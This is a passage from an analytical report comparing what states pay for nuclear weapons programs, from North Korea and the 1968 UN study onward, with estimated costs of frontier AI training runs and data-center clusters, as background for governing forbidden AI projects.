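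The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve* puts the cost of North Korea's nuclear program at $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion and itemizes part of it. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) estimated $600 million to $700 million for a uranium refinery, fuel plants and reactors, and $200 million to $400 million for centrifuges and an enrichment plant. It expected each future nuclear test to cost $110 million to $160 million.

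The reported parts don't quite sum to KIDA's total. North Korea had carried out six tests, and if each had cost as much as a future test, they would bring the total to between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. KIDA's range leaves only $300 million to $500 million for all six, or $50 million to $83 million each. Perhaps KIDA thought earlier tests were cheaper, or the press reports left something out.

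The total seems to cover weapons development but not the missiles. KIDA separately estimated that the missile tests of early 2022 cost $400 million to $650 million. North Korea fired about thirty ballistic missiles in those months, which implies an average of $13 million to $22 million each. Other analysts quoted by the Associated Press thought a launch might cost $2 million to $10 million. The cost varies a lot by missile type. ICAN cites an intelligence source who told a South Korean newspaper that a short-range launch cost up to $5 million and an intercontinental one up to $45 million.

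ICAN also cites the Bank of Korea's estimate that North Korea's gross national income (GNI) was 44.4 trillion South Korean won, or about $31 billion, in 2024. GNI is GDP plus net income from abroad, and for North Korea the two are close. KIDA's total is 3.5% to 5.1% of that income, or an average of 0.07% to 0.10% a year when spread over 50 years.

Some years were much more expensive than the average. North Korea carried out two nuclear tests in 2016. At KIDA's estimated price for a future test, they would have cost $220 million to $320 million, or 0.7% to 1.0% of national income, excluding the program's other spending that year.

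### ICAN's estimate for North Korea

ICAN assumes that North Korea spends 35% of its national income on the military and 6% of that on nuclear weapons, which comes to 2.1% of national income. It doesn't estimate the cost of individual facilities. ICAN's estimate for 2021 was $642 million, as reported in the Inquirer's *North Korea spent as much as $642 million on nukes in 2021* (2022). Its latest report, published in June 2026, gives $656 million for 2025, but uses national income for 2024.

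The 35% comes from a South Korean think tank's estimate for 2009. The 6% comes from Blair and Brown, who estimated a core cost of $0.5 billion out of $8.8 billion in military spending for 2011. North Korea has carried out four of its six nuclear tests since 2011. ICAN keeps both percentages fixed, so its estimate changes only with national income and the exchange rate. If the economy shrank by a tenth, so would the estimate, even if North Korea opened a new enrichment plant that year.

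Changing either assumption changes the estimate substantially. The table uses 2024 national income of $31.2 billion. The 20% military share is only an illustration. Blair and Brown consider a 10% nuclear share typical of most nuclear states and say France's share was 30% at the height of its early program.

| Nuclear share of military spending | Military takes 20% of national income | Military takes 35% of national income |
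|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2% ($0.4 billion) | 2.1% ($0.7 billion) |
| 10% | 2.0% ($0.6 billion) | 3.5% ($1.1 billion) |
| 30% | 6.0% ($1.9 billion) | 10.5% ($3.3 billion) |

Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who designed ICAN's method, calls its findings "a best estimate" in Ploughshares' *Why What We Don't Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem* and says government secrecy allows only an approximation. For North Korea, even the order of magnitude is uncertain. Blair and Brown say that China spent nearly its whole defence budget on nuclear programs in the early years, which makes a 30% nuclear share seem less extreme.

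ICAN's estimates of North Korea's nuclear spending in 2021, 2024 and 2025 add up to $1.9 billion, more than KIDA's highest estimate for half a century of spending. This is partly because ICAN tries to include missiles and the cost of running the arsenal. But KIDA's estimate for a few months of missile tests equals most or all of ICAN's estimate for a year. Either those tests cost less than KIDA thought, or North Korea spends more on nuclear weapons than ICAN assumes.

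### Cheap and unpaid labour

Some observers told the Associated Press that KIDA shouldn't have used foreign prices, because the North Korean government doesn't have to pay for labour or land. Lee Illwoo, a South Korean defence analyst, added that North Korea might make its own parts or get them from China for little or nothing. If they are right, KIDA's total is higher than what the government paid.

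How much KIDA's $1.6 billion estimate exceeds North Korea's actual cost depends on labour's share of the work, which nobody outside the country knows. If labour made up half of the estimate and North Korea paid a tenth of foreign wages, the cost would fall to about $0.9 billion. Wages that low are plausible, since ICAN cites an average state salary of around $1,400 a year.

The effect on the GDP share is less clear. The Bank of Korea values North Korean output at South Korean prices, which probably makes the economy look larger in dollars than it would at local prices. Because the program's cost and GDP are both measured at foreign prices, the GDP share may be closer to the true burden than the dollar figure is to what North Korea actually paid. Using unpaid workers also burdens the country, because they could have been growing food or building something else. The Citizen reported that North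 Korea was 860,000 tonnes short of food in 2022, and KIDA estimated that $1.6 billion could have bought up to about 2 million tonnes of rice.

North Korea's leaders have kept funding the nuclear program despite the hardship. Hong Min, an analyst at a South Korean state institute, told the Associated Press that the ruling party completely controls the arms industry and faces few budget constraints. North Korea is therefore a poor guide to what other governments would accept, but its program shows that a low national income alone doesn't prevent a state from building nuclear weapons.

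Cheap labour would help much less with an AI project that has to import its chips. The hypothetical state in the first section spent $4.6 billion in its most expensive year. That is about 15% of North Korea's national income, or seven times ICAN's estimate of what the country spends on nuclear weapons. It is also about 1.1% of Pakistan's GDP, equal to the highest estimate of what Pakistan spends on its arsenal.

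## Comparative studies of which states built nuclear weapons

Pakistan and North Korea could pay for nuclear weapons, so most other countries could too. Yet Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, counts only ten states that have tested a nuclear explosive or probably built one. The blog compares their economies in the year each could first have carried out a test. Adjusted for inflation, Israel's economy in 1967 was smaller than North Korea's in 2006 and about a hundredth the size of the American economy in 1945. More than a hundred countries now have larger economies than Israel had then.

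The number of states that can afford a bomb is a poor predictor of how many will build one. It has become a worse predictor over time, because bombs have become much cheaper and few states have responded by building them.

### Why later programs cost less

In 1967, the UN Secretary-General asked twelve experts, from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Sweden, to estimate what nuclear weapons would cost a country that had none. Their unanimous report, *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (1968), assumes that such a country, if it wanted a few bombs a year, would choose plutonium, because a uranium plant of the type then in use would cost $750 million to $1 billion. The table gives their estimates for two ten-year programs, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

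| Item | Ten warheads | One hundred warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 70 | 151 |
| Design and manufacture | 18 | 18 |
| Testing | 12 | 15 |
| Storage and maintenance | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 104 | 188 |
| Average per warhead | 10.4 | 1.9 |

A hundred warheads cost less than twice as much as ten, because both programs need a reactor, a chemical plant and a bomb factory. Delivery systems cost far more than the warheads. The experts estimated that a modest force of 100 warheads, 30 to 50 jet bombers and 50 medium-range missiles would cost at least $1.7 billion over ten years, with warheads making up about 11% of the total.

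South Africa's later experience suggests that the $104 million estimate for a small program was reasonable. That estimate is about $475 million in 1995 dollars, or $48 million per warhead. South Africa's published total was roughly $200 million, or $33 million for each of its six weapons, but that total probably leaves out the enrichment plant, and South Africa never conducted a nuclear test.

The Manhattan Project cost about $3.5 billion in 1967 dollars, nearly 19 times the experts' figure for a hundred warheads. Part of the difference, as the experts noted, is that a newcomer could skip the pioneers' costly dead ends. But even a plutonium-only Manhattan Project would have cost about $1.6 billion, more than eight times their figure. The rest of the saving presumably came from building on a smaller scale, taking longer and using two decades of experience with reactors.

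Better technology made an even bigger difference to the uranium route. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by pushing it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of the two methods from a 2014 article by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department. The diffusion plant employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. With centrifuges, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

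The UN experts had also estimated that a centrifuge plant making 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for two bombs by their reckoning, would cost $130 million. Half of that sum is about $460 million in 2014 dollars, or 23 times Kemp's figure. Not all of that gap is a fall in price, because governments had classified most centrifuge research and the experts admitted that they had little reliable information about costs. Kemp's figure is also a minimum and covers only the plant.

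Some countries benefited from copying others' technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The transfer began with A. Q. Khan's job at a Dutch engineering firm. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Khan gained access to centrifuge designs because the firm did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European enrichment company. Pakistan also sent purchasing agents to its embassies to buy what it couldn't make.

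Most countries with centrifuges developed them without foreign help. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) reviews centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic machine without foreign assistance. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 built theirs without such assistance, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal staff and equipment. Copying seems to have saved time and trouble without being essential.

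American officials once expected copying to matter more. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes studies for the US Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1960s. They concluded that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and an advanced country's help to build a centrifuge plant, and would have trouble keeping the whole plant secret. Kemp attributes the change to the spread of ordinary engineering skills and machine tools, since the centrifuge itself stayed the same. According to Jenkins, he still thinks export controls have some value because they force a state to develop its own machines and solve its own problems.

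### States with the means and no bomb

To assess who could afford a nuclear force, the UN experts also compared its cost with the defence, education and health budgets of 50 large countries. About 20 had a total defence budget larger than the $170 million a year that the modest force would cost. But the experts thought only about seven countries without nuclear weapons could add that sum without diverting a major part of their engineers and scientists from useful work. The warheads alone would need about 500 scientists and 1,300 engineers.

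This would have failed badly as a forecast. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada were among the largest economies without nuclear weapons in 1967, and none of them has built a bomb. Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have, and probably only India was among the experts' seven. The experts estimated the cost of a force with missiles, but a state that is determined to have a weapon can build a cheaper force. South Africa settled for a few bombs and its existing aircraft.

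Even among countries that developed the technology, many did not build a bomb. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most of the countries in his study, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of a bomb, apparently because they were satisfied with having the option. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach used a broader test, counting every country that had a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel at some time between 1939 and 2012. They found about 30, roughly three times as many as built a bomb.

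Even that ratio overstates how often capacity leads to weapons. Some countries on the list, such as Pakistan, built their plants because they had already decided to seek a bomb. The list also leaves out countries that could have built a plant but did not.

Kemp attributes the restraint mainly to politics, because most states that could build nuclear weapons have no serious enemy and value their trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of these weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a similar view from Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

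The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, probably helped as well. In 2014, Jenkins counted nine states known or suspected to have carried on secret nuclear work after joining it, and wrote that seven of them had given up well short of a weapon. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from other causes, since states with little interest in a bomb had less reason to refuse to sign.

### Statistical studies of wealth and threats

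Political scientists have tried to measure how much capacity and motive each affect whether a state builds nuclear weapons. Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, built the first statistical model of this. He rejected the idea that states build a bomb once they have the technology, and found that political and military factors explained their decisions.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will enter a stage in a given year if it hasn't done so yet. Each characteristic of the state multiplies that chance. Suppose a typical state has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a program, and a hostile neighbour triples it to 1.5%. Over 30 years, the chance of starting rises from 14% to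 36%. (These numbers are invented.)

Singh and Way found that economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy all made proliferation more likely. Among poor countries, economic growth was associated with a higher chance of starting a program, but beyond a certain level of income, further growth was associated with a lower chance. If that is right, counting rich states is an especially bad way to predict how many will build nuclear weapons.

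Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) treat starting a program and possessing a weapon as separate outcomes. In *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006), they justify this by pointing out that a state has nearly always needed a program before it could have a weapon. They measured technical capacity with an index of the materials, specialists and industries that a bomb requires, and estimated the probability of each outcome for each country and year. Security threats mattered for both outcomes, technical capacity helped explain which states started a program, and economic strength helped explain which states obtained a bomb.

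Both studies therefore support a weaker version of the premise, in which a state without money or industry is unlikely to try to build nuclear weapons and less likely to succeed. They can't easily show whether money or fear matters more, because there is no common unit for comparing an extra $1,000 of income with a hostile neighbour. Wealth and protection also tend to go together. Many of the richest non-nuclear countries are American allies, so a model may overestimate the effect of wealth on restraint and underestimate the effect of the alliance, or the reverse.

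Earlier statistical work had found that a country's type of government had almost no effect on whether it pursued nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) thought this odd, since Libya under Gaddafi and Iraq under Saddam Hussein had both pursued them. They separated dictatorships in which one person holds power from other undemocratic governments, and found that personal dictators were much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

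### Few cases, disputed dates and bad management

All these results come from very few events. A dataset covering 150 countries for 50 years has 7,500 rows, but at most ten of them record a country getting its first bomb. The rows aren't independent either, since a country's rivals and income change little from one year to the next. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a model to predict proliferation, but so few states were at any stage of it that they had to test the model on past years. They treated Singh and Way's classification as correct, so any mistake in it would also have affected the test.

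Nuclear weapons programs seldom have clear dates, so researchers are likely to make mistakes in dating them. South Africa had its first device by 1982 but none that met its own standards until 1987, and a researcher could defend either as the year it acquired a weapon. Public statements are little help in dating programs. Bhutto told Pakistani scientists to build a bomb in 1972, yet Debs and Monteiro quote him as saying in 1974 that Pakistan wouldn't risk its economic future on a nuclear program if its conventional forces were adequate. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan objected in 2009 that the main datasets give different start and end dates for programs, so a finding may depend on which dates the researcher chose.

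Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, raises a different objection, that money seldom held programs back. By his count in 2012, all seven countries that began a dedicated weapons program before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began one after 1970, only three had succeeded, in about 17 years. The technology had become cheaper and better known by then, so cost can't explain the slowdown. Hymans blames leaders who interfered with their scientists, demanded quick results and rewarded loyalty over competence.

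Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that running a research and development program is still hard, and that politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya is the stronger evidence because it had access to a working foreign design. But later programs also faced export controls, sanctions and, in Iraq's case, air strikes, so management probably isn't the whole explanation. If Hymans, Way and Weeks are broadly right, the rulers who most want a bomb are often among the least able to get one.

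### What may apply to AI

The safest lesson for AI is that the number of states able to pay for a forbidden project is an upper limit on how many will attempt one. The number that try could be far lower, and the number that succeed lower still. About a third of the states capable of building nuclear weapons tried to, but that doesn't mean only a third of capable states would attempt a forbidden AI project.

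AI has commercial uses, so a state can want it without facing an enemy. Italy and Sweden could forgo nuclear weapons at little cost to their economies, but a state that forgoes a more capable AI model might lose revenue and productivity. A state gains less by building a forbidden model if the regime allows models that can do most of the profitable work.

Commercial use also makes it cheaper to keep the option open. The UN experts estimated that a small weapons program would cost $6 million a year instead of $11 million if it could get its plutonium from a large power reactor. Yet few civil nuclear power programs have led to weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a power program gives a state more technical capacity, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. A country whose AI industry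 depends on foreign chips and customers would also have more to lose from sanctions than one that makes its own chips and sells mainly at home.

Management may be less of an obstacle for a forbidden AI project than it was for the bomb. Libya had to create a research organisation almost from nothing, whereas a state with a successful AI company could assign an existing team to the work. But the best researchers could resign or emigrate, and a government that tried to stop them might cause the kind of management problems Hymans describes.

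The effect of alliances is harder to apply to AI. A nuclear-armed ally can promise to retaliate on a country's behalf, which removes much of the country's reason for having its own bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI might be guaranteed access to an ally's models, but the ally could cut off that access at any time. And if the rules bound every country, the ally would have no forbidden model to share.

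## Cost models of AI training runs

Companies rarely publish the cost of training a particular model. Outsiders estimate it much as the Korean analysts priced North Korea's bomb, by working out what the project used and multiplying those quantities by prices elsewhere. The AI estimates have better inputs, because manufacturers publish the speed of their chips and many companies rent the chips out by the hour.

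### From FLOP to dollars

A cost estimate usually starts with the amount of computation in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If the developer has published the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it learned from), analysts commonly approximate the computation as FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Without those numbers, outsiders have to estimate the cost from the computing cluster. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the gap shows how uncertain outside estimates are.

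The next step is to convert FLOP into chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. No chip runs at its advertised peak speed throughout, because it spends time waiting for data from other chips, so the estimate includes a utilisation rate, the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves:

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The last step is to price a chip-hour, either at the market rent or at its cost to the chip's owner. The table shows the calculation using the owner's cost for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. All amounts are in 2025 dollars.

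| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | Published estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Speed of one H100 | Peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 57% utilisation | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Chip-hours | Size ÷ speed ÷ 3,600 | 246 million |
| Price of one chip | About $500,000 for 16 | $31,000 |
| Chip with its share of a server | Server adds 40% | $44,000 |
| Chip with server and networking | Networking is 19% of the finished cluster | $54,000 |
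| Hardware used up | 32% of its value per year of use, or $1.97 an hour | $485 million |
| Electricity | 1.28 kilowatts per chip at $0.13 per kilowatt-hour | $40 million |
| Run cost | | $525 million |

The chip price comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the allowances for servers, networking and loss of value come from Cottier and colleagues. The chip-hours and power figures are from Epoch AI. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, other equipment roughly doubles that, cooling adds a fifth, and average draw is about three-quarters of the maximum.

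The table's run cost is for chips that were new when the run began. If they were a year old, they would have lost 28% of their value, and the run cost would fall to about $390 million. Epoch AI's own estimate is $490 million, which it reached by two methods, one using chip rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and the other using depreciation and electricity.

The 57% utilisation rate is the least certain entry. It is calculated from the published FLOP and chip-hours, and it looks high. For runs on the H800, a version of the H100 sold in China with slower connections between chips, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. They assume even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips then spend much of their time generating answers. At 35% utilisation, a run of Grok 4's size would take 400 million chip-hours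 and cost about $860 million. Either the FLOP estimate is too high, the chip-hour estimate is too low, or xAI ran its cluster unusually well. The FLOP and chip-hour estimates both rest on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

Using fewer chips for longer hardly changes the run cost but greatly reduces the capital cost, so a poorer state could save money by training more slowly. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours, for example, could be 100,000 chips running for 102 days or 50,000 running for 205. But Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Finishing a run of this size in nine months would take about 37,000 H100s, which would cost $2 billion at the table's price, or four times the run cost.

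### Costs from 2016 to 2023

In the main historical study, Cottier and colleagues used three methods to estimate training costs. They prefer the owner's method. The second method uses cloud rental prices, and the third adds the cost of experiments and research staff. The third took so much extra work that they applied it to only four models.

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates the trend from 45 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they were released. The cost of a training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on hardware rental prices grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. The most expensive run of 2017, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost $600,000, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. If the trend held, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

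On average, chips made up 44% of a run's cost, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. In the third method, which also counts staff, hardware made up 47% to 65% of the total.

The staff cost estimate is rough because the companies' payroll data isn't public. For most models, the study counted the contributors named in the developer's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model, and estimated typical pay at $330,000 a year, including shares. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, equivalent to 57 full-time staff costing about $19 million a year.

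Google's Gemini Ultra needed more computation than GPT-4 but cost less, about $30 million. One reason is that Google designs its own chips and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each chip cost Google about $5,000, when Nvidia's A100 sold for around $15,000. A state with its own chip industry might get a similar discount, but it would first have to pay to create that industry. The other reason is that, under the accounting method used, Google's chips had already lost more than half their value by the time training began.

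Individual estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia chips, and by a factor of five for Google's. Only two of the models allowed a check against real spending:

- Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million. The owner's method gave $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million.
- BLOOM, a model from an open research project, cost about $1.2 million, judging by its grant and its share of the project's energy use. The owner's method gave $0.8 million and the rental method $2.0 million.

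The owner's method gave estimates that were too low both times. Two small models are not enough evidence of a general bias, but a government planning a budget would be wise to treat such estimates as closer to a minimum. The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that changes every model's estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the trend.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

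Costs have probably grown somewhat faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Its other figures imply about the same rate, since the computation used in frontier runs has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Costs rose a little more slowly from GPT-4 to Grok 4, going from $40 million to $490 million in 28 months, or 2.9 times a year, ignoring inflation.

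In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It shows roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4, to about the level Grok 4 had reached a year earlier. Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published computation estimates for the 2026 frontier models whose parameters companies keep private.

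This gap in disclosure does not mean that runs have stopped growing. A year after Grok 4, the largest run would have cost $1.2 billion at the older growth rate and $1.7 billion at the newer one. But companies don't make every model bigger than the last. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less computation to train than the earlier GPT-4.5.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known training cost is probably the one the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for its V3 model in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the H800 chip-hours used in each phase of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

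| Phase | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The chip-hours are believable. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the approximation above gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Completing that in the hours of main training requires 35% utilisation, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

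The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run is misleading when compared with a whole company's spending. It is about a thousandth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024, but OpenAI's figure covers a year of research on many models. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of another run. Grok 4's run cost about 90 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's and used about 150 times as many FLOP, so DeepSeek paid more per operation, and its run was cheap because it was small.

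In the same paragraph that gives the total, DeepSeek says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much that part contributed.) V3's design came largely from the company's previous model, V2, whose development cost isn't in the total. The total also seems to exclude the cost of a separate reasoning model from which DeepSeek transferred skills to V3, which would explain how the final tuning could cost just $10,000.

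DeepSeek's headline figure of about $6 million also excludes the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $110 million at the price per chip in the Grok 4 table, so $6 million would buy less than a tenth of the chips.

### How much computing goes to experiments

There are two kinds of evidence on the cost of experiments, and they give quite different answers. One kind looks at the development of a single model. Cottier and colleagues collected several examples:

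- The smaller published versions of GPT-3 used about 14% as much computation as the main run. This leaves out failures and anything OpenAI didn't publish.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- The final run for BLOOM used only 37% of the project's energy.

By one estimate, total computation is probably 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. The ratio can be similar for small academic projects. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a way of reusing a model's layers, discloses 3,700 chip-hours for its main published results and another 7,000 for unpublished exploratory work, so the total was 2.9 times the figure for the main results.

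The other kind of evidence is a company's entire R&D computing bill. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply that the ratio of R&D computing costs to the cost of final runs was 10.4 at OpenAI, 8.1 at Z.ai and 4.4 at MiniMax. These ratios are much higher because a company's bill includes basic research, models it never releases and early work on the next generation.

None of the three shares is precise. OpenAI's $5 billion is partly a guess, because press reports gave $3 billion for training plus $1 billion for research and said the research cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Final runs are 9.6% of the total on that assumption, but would be 12% without the doubling and 8% with three years.

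The share of MiniMax's bill that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, though that is probably too low because the bill still includes research on them. Z.ai's bill omits the hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

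All three are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Anthropic's stock market filing doesn't separate final runs from research, so it doesn't provide a fourth case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and its own use of its models. If final runs took the same share as at the other three companies, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. That sum would cover several models, and no one outside the company knows whether the old shares still apply. The estimate still suggests that a $1 billion run was affordable in 2026.

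### From run cost to program cost

Estimating a program's cost from the cost of a training run requires multiplying twice, once to account for experiments and once for staff. Cottier and colleagues found that staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, so including staff multiplies the computing bill by 1.4 to 2.0. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Computing made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Total operating expenses were therefore 1.7 times the computing bill, although they also include sales and administration.

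| Basis for the estimate | Experiments | Staff | Program cost ÷ run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, few wrong turns | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| MiniMax's R&D | 4.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
| OpenAI's R&D | 10.4 | 2.0 | 21 |

A reasonable range for a project's total cost is therefore 3 to 20 times the cost of the training run. The high end is probably too high for a state that wants a single model, since it combines OpenAI's research spending on many projects with the largest staff share. The low end applies to a state that takes over a company whose researchers already know what works, because the company has already paid for most of the mistakes. A state that starts with a new team should expect a multiple nearer the middle, as Z.ai's ratio suggests.

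For a model of Grok 4's size, the cost range is $1.5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 dollars. That would be 0.3% to 2% of one year's GDP for the hypothetical state with a $500 billion economy, compared with 0.84% for the Manhattan Project. For DeepSeek-V3, the range is $17 million to $110 million, which is still modest but no longer an amount a university could afford.

With these multipliers, computing is priced by the hour, as if the project could rent it. A state that has to buy its chips needs enough for both the experiments and the final run. Suppose it wants a model of Grok 4's size within two years and its chips are never idle. With MiniMax's ratio of experiments to final runs, it would need about 62,000 H100s, costing $3.3 billion. With OpenAI's ratio, it would need about 146,000, costing $7.9 billion.

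## What frontier clusters and company budgets cost

Outsiders can estimate the price of a whole cluster fairly well, because large data centers show up in satellite images and their builders have to file permits. The biggest technology companies also publish what they spend on equipment and buildings, but those totals cover far more than one AI project.

### What the largest clusters cost

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025. The leading cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI) and housed in a former Electrolux building in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the cost of the whole site, including the building and its power equipment, at $10.5 billion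 in the same month.

The largest sites are now several times bigger. The table compares Colossus in early 2025 with the five largest sites in late November 2026, as ranked by Epoch AI. "Computing power" here means the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Cluster | Computing power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Capital cost (billions of 2025 dollars) | Cost per H100-equivalent |
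|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 278 | 200,000 | 10.5 | $52,500 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 24.2 | $31,400 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 25.7 | $33,400 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 31.2 | $30,600 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 39.3 | $48,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 47.3 | $32,100 |

The costs of Fairwater Atlanta, Prometheus and Colossus 2 are calculated from Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. In *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI last estimated that site's cost at $35.8 billion in August, when the site was smaller, and expected the cost to reach $58.0 billion by early 2027.

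These figures are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts use satellite photographs to identify the cooling units, calculate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much electricity the computers use. Where they can, they check the result against permits and company statements. They then multiply the power by $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW), of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Abilene's $31.2 billion could therefore be as low as $22 billion or as high as $44 billion, even if the price per gigawatt is right.

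A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and prices had not fallen since then. A site's computing equipment as a whole draws about 14% more power than its servers alone, so the same price is nearly $39 billion per gigawatt of computing power. Many announcements instead use the power of the entire facility, including cooling, for which Epoch AI's usual figure is $30 billion per gigawatt.

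Spending on a frontier cluster can build up in stages, as it did at Abilene, Texas. The campus has eight buildings, each with about 127,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $3.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Land clearing began in May 2024, the first building opened in September 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the last two opened in November 2026. A state with less money could stop after one building and still have a useful cluster, whereas a half-built plutonium works at Hanford would have given the Manhattan Project no plutonium.

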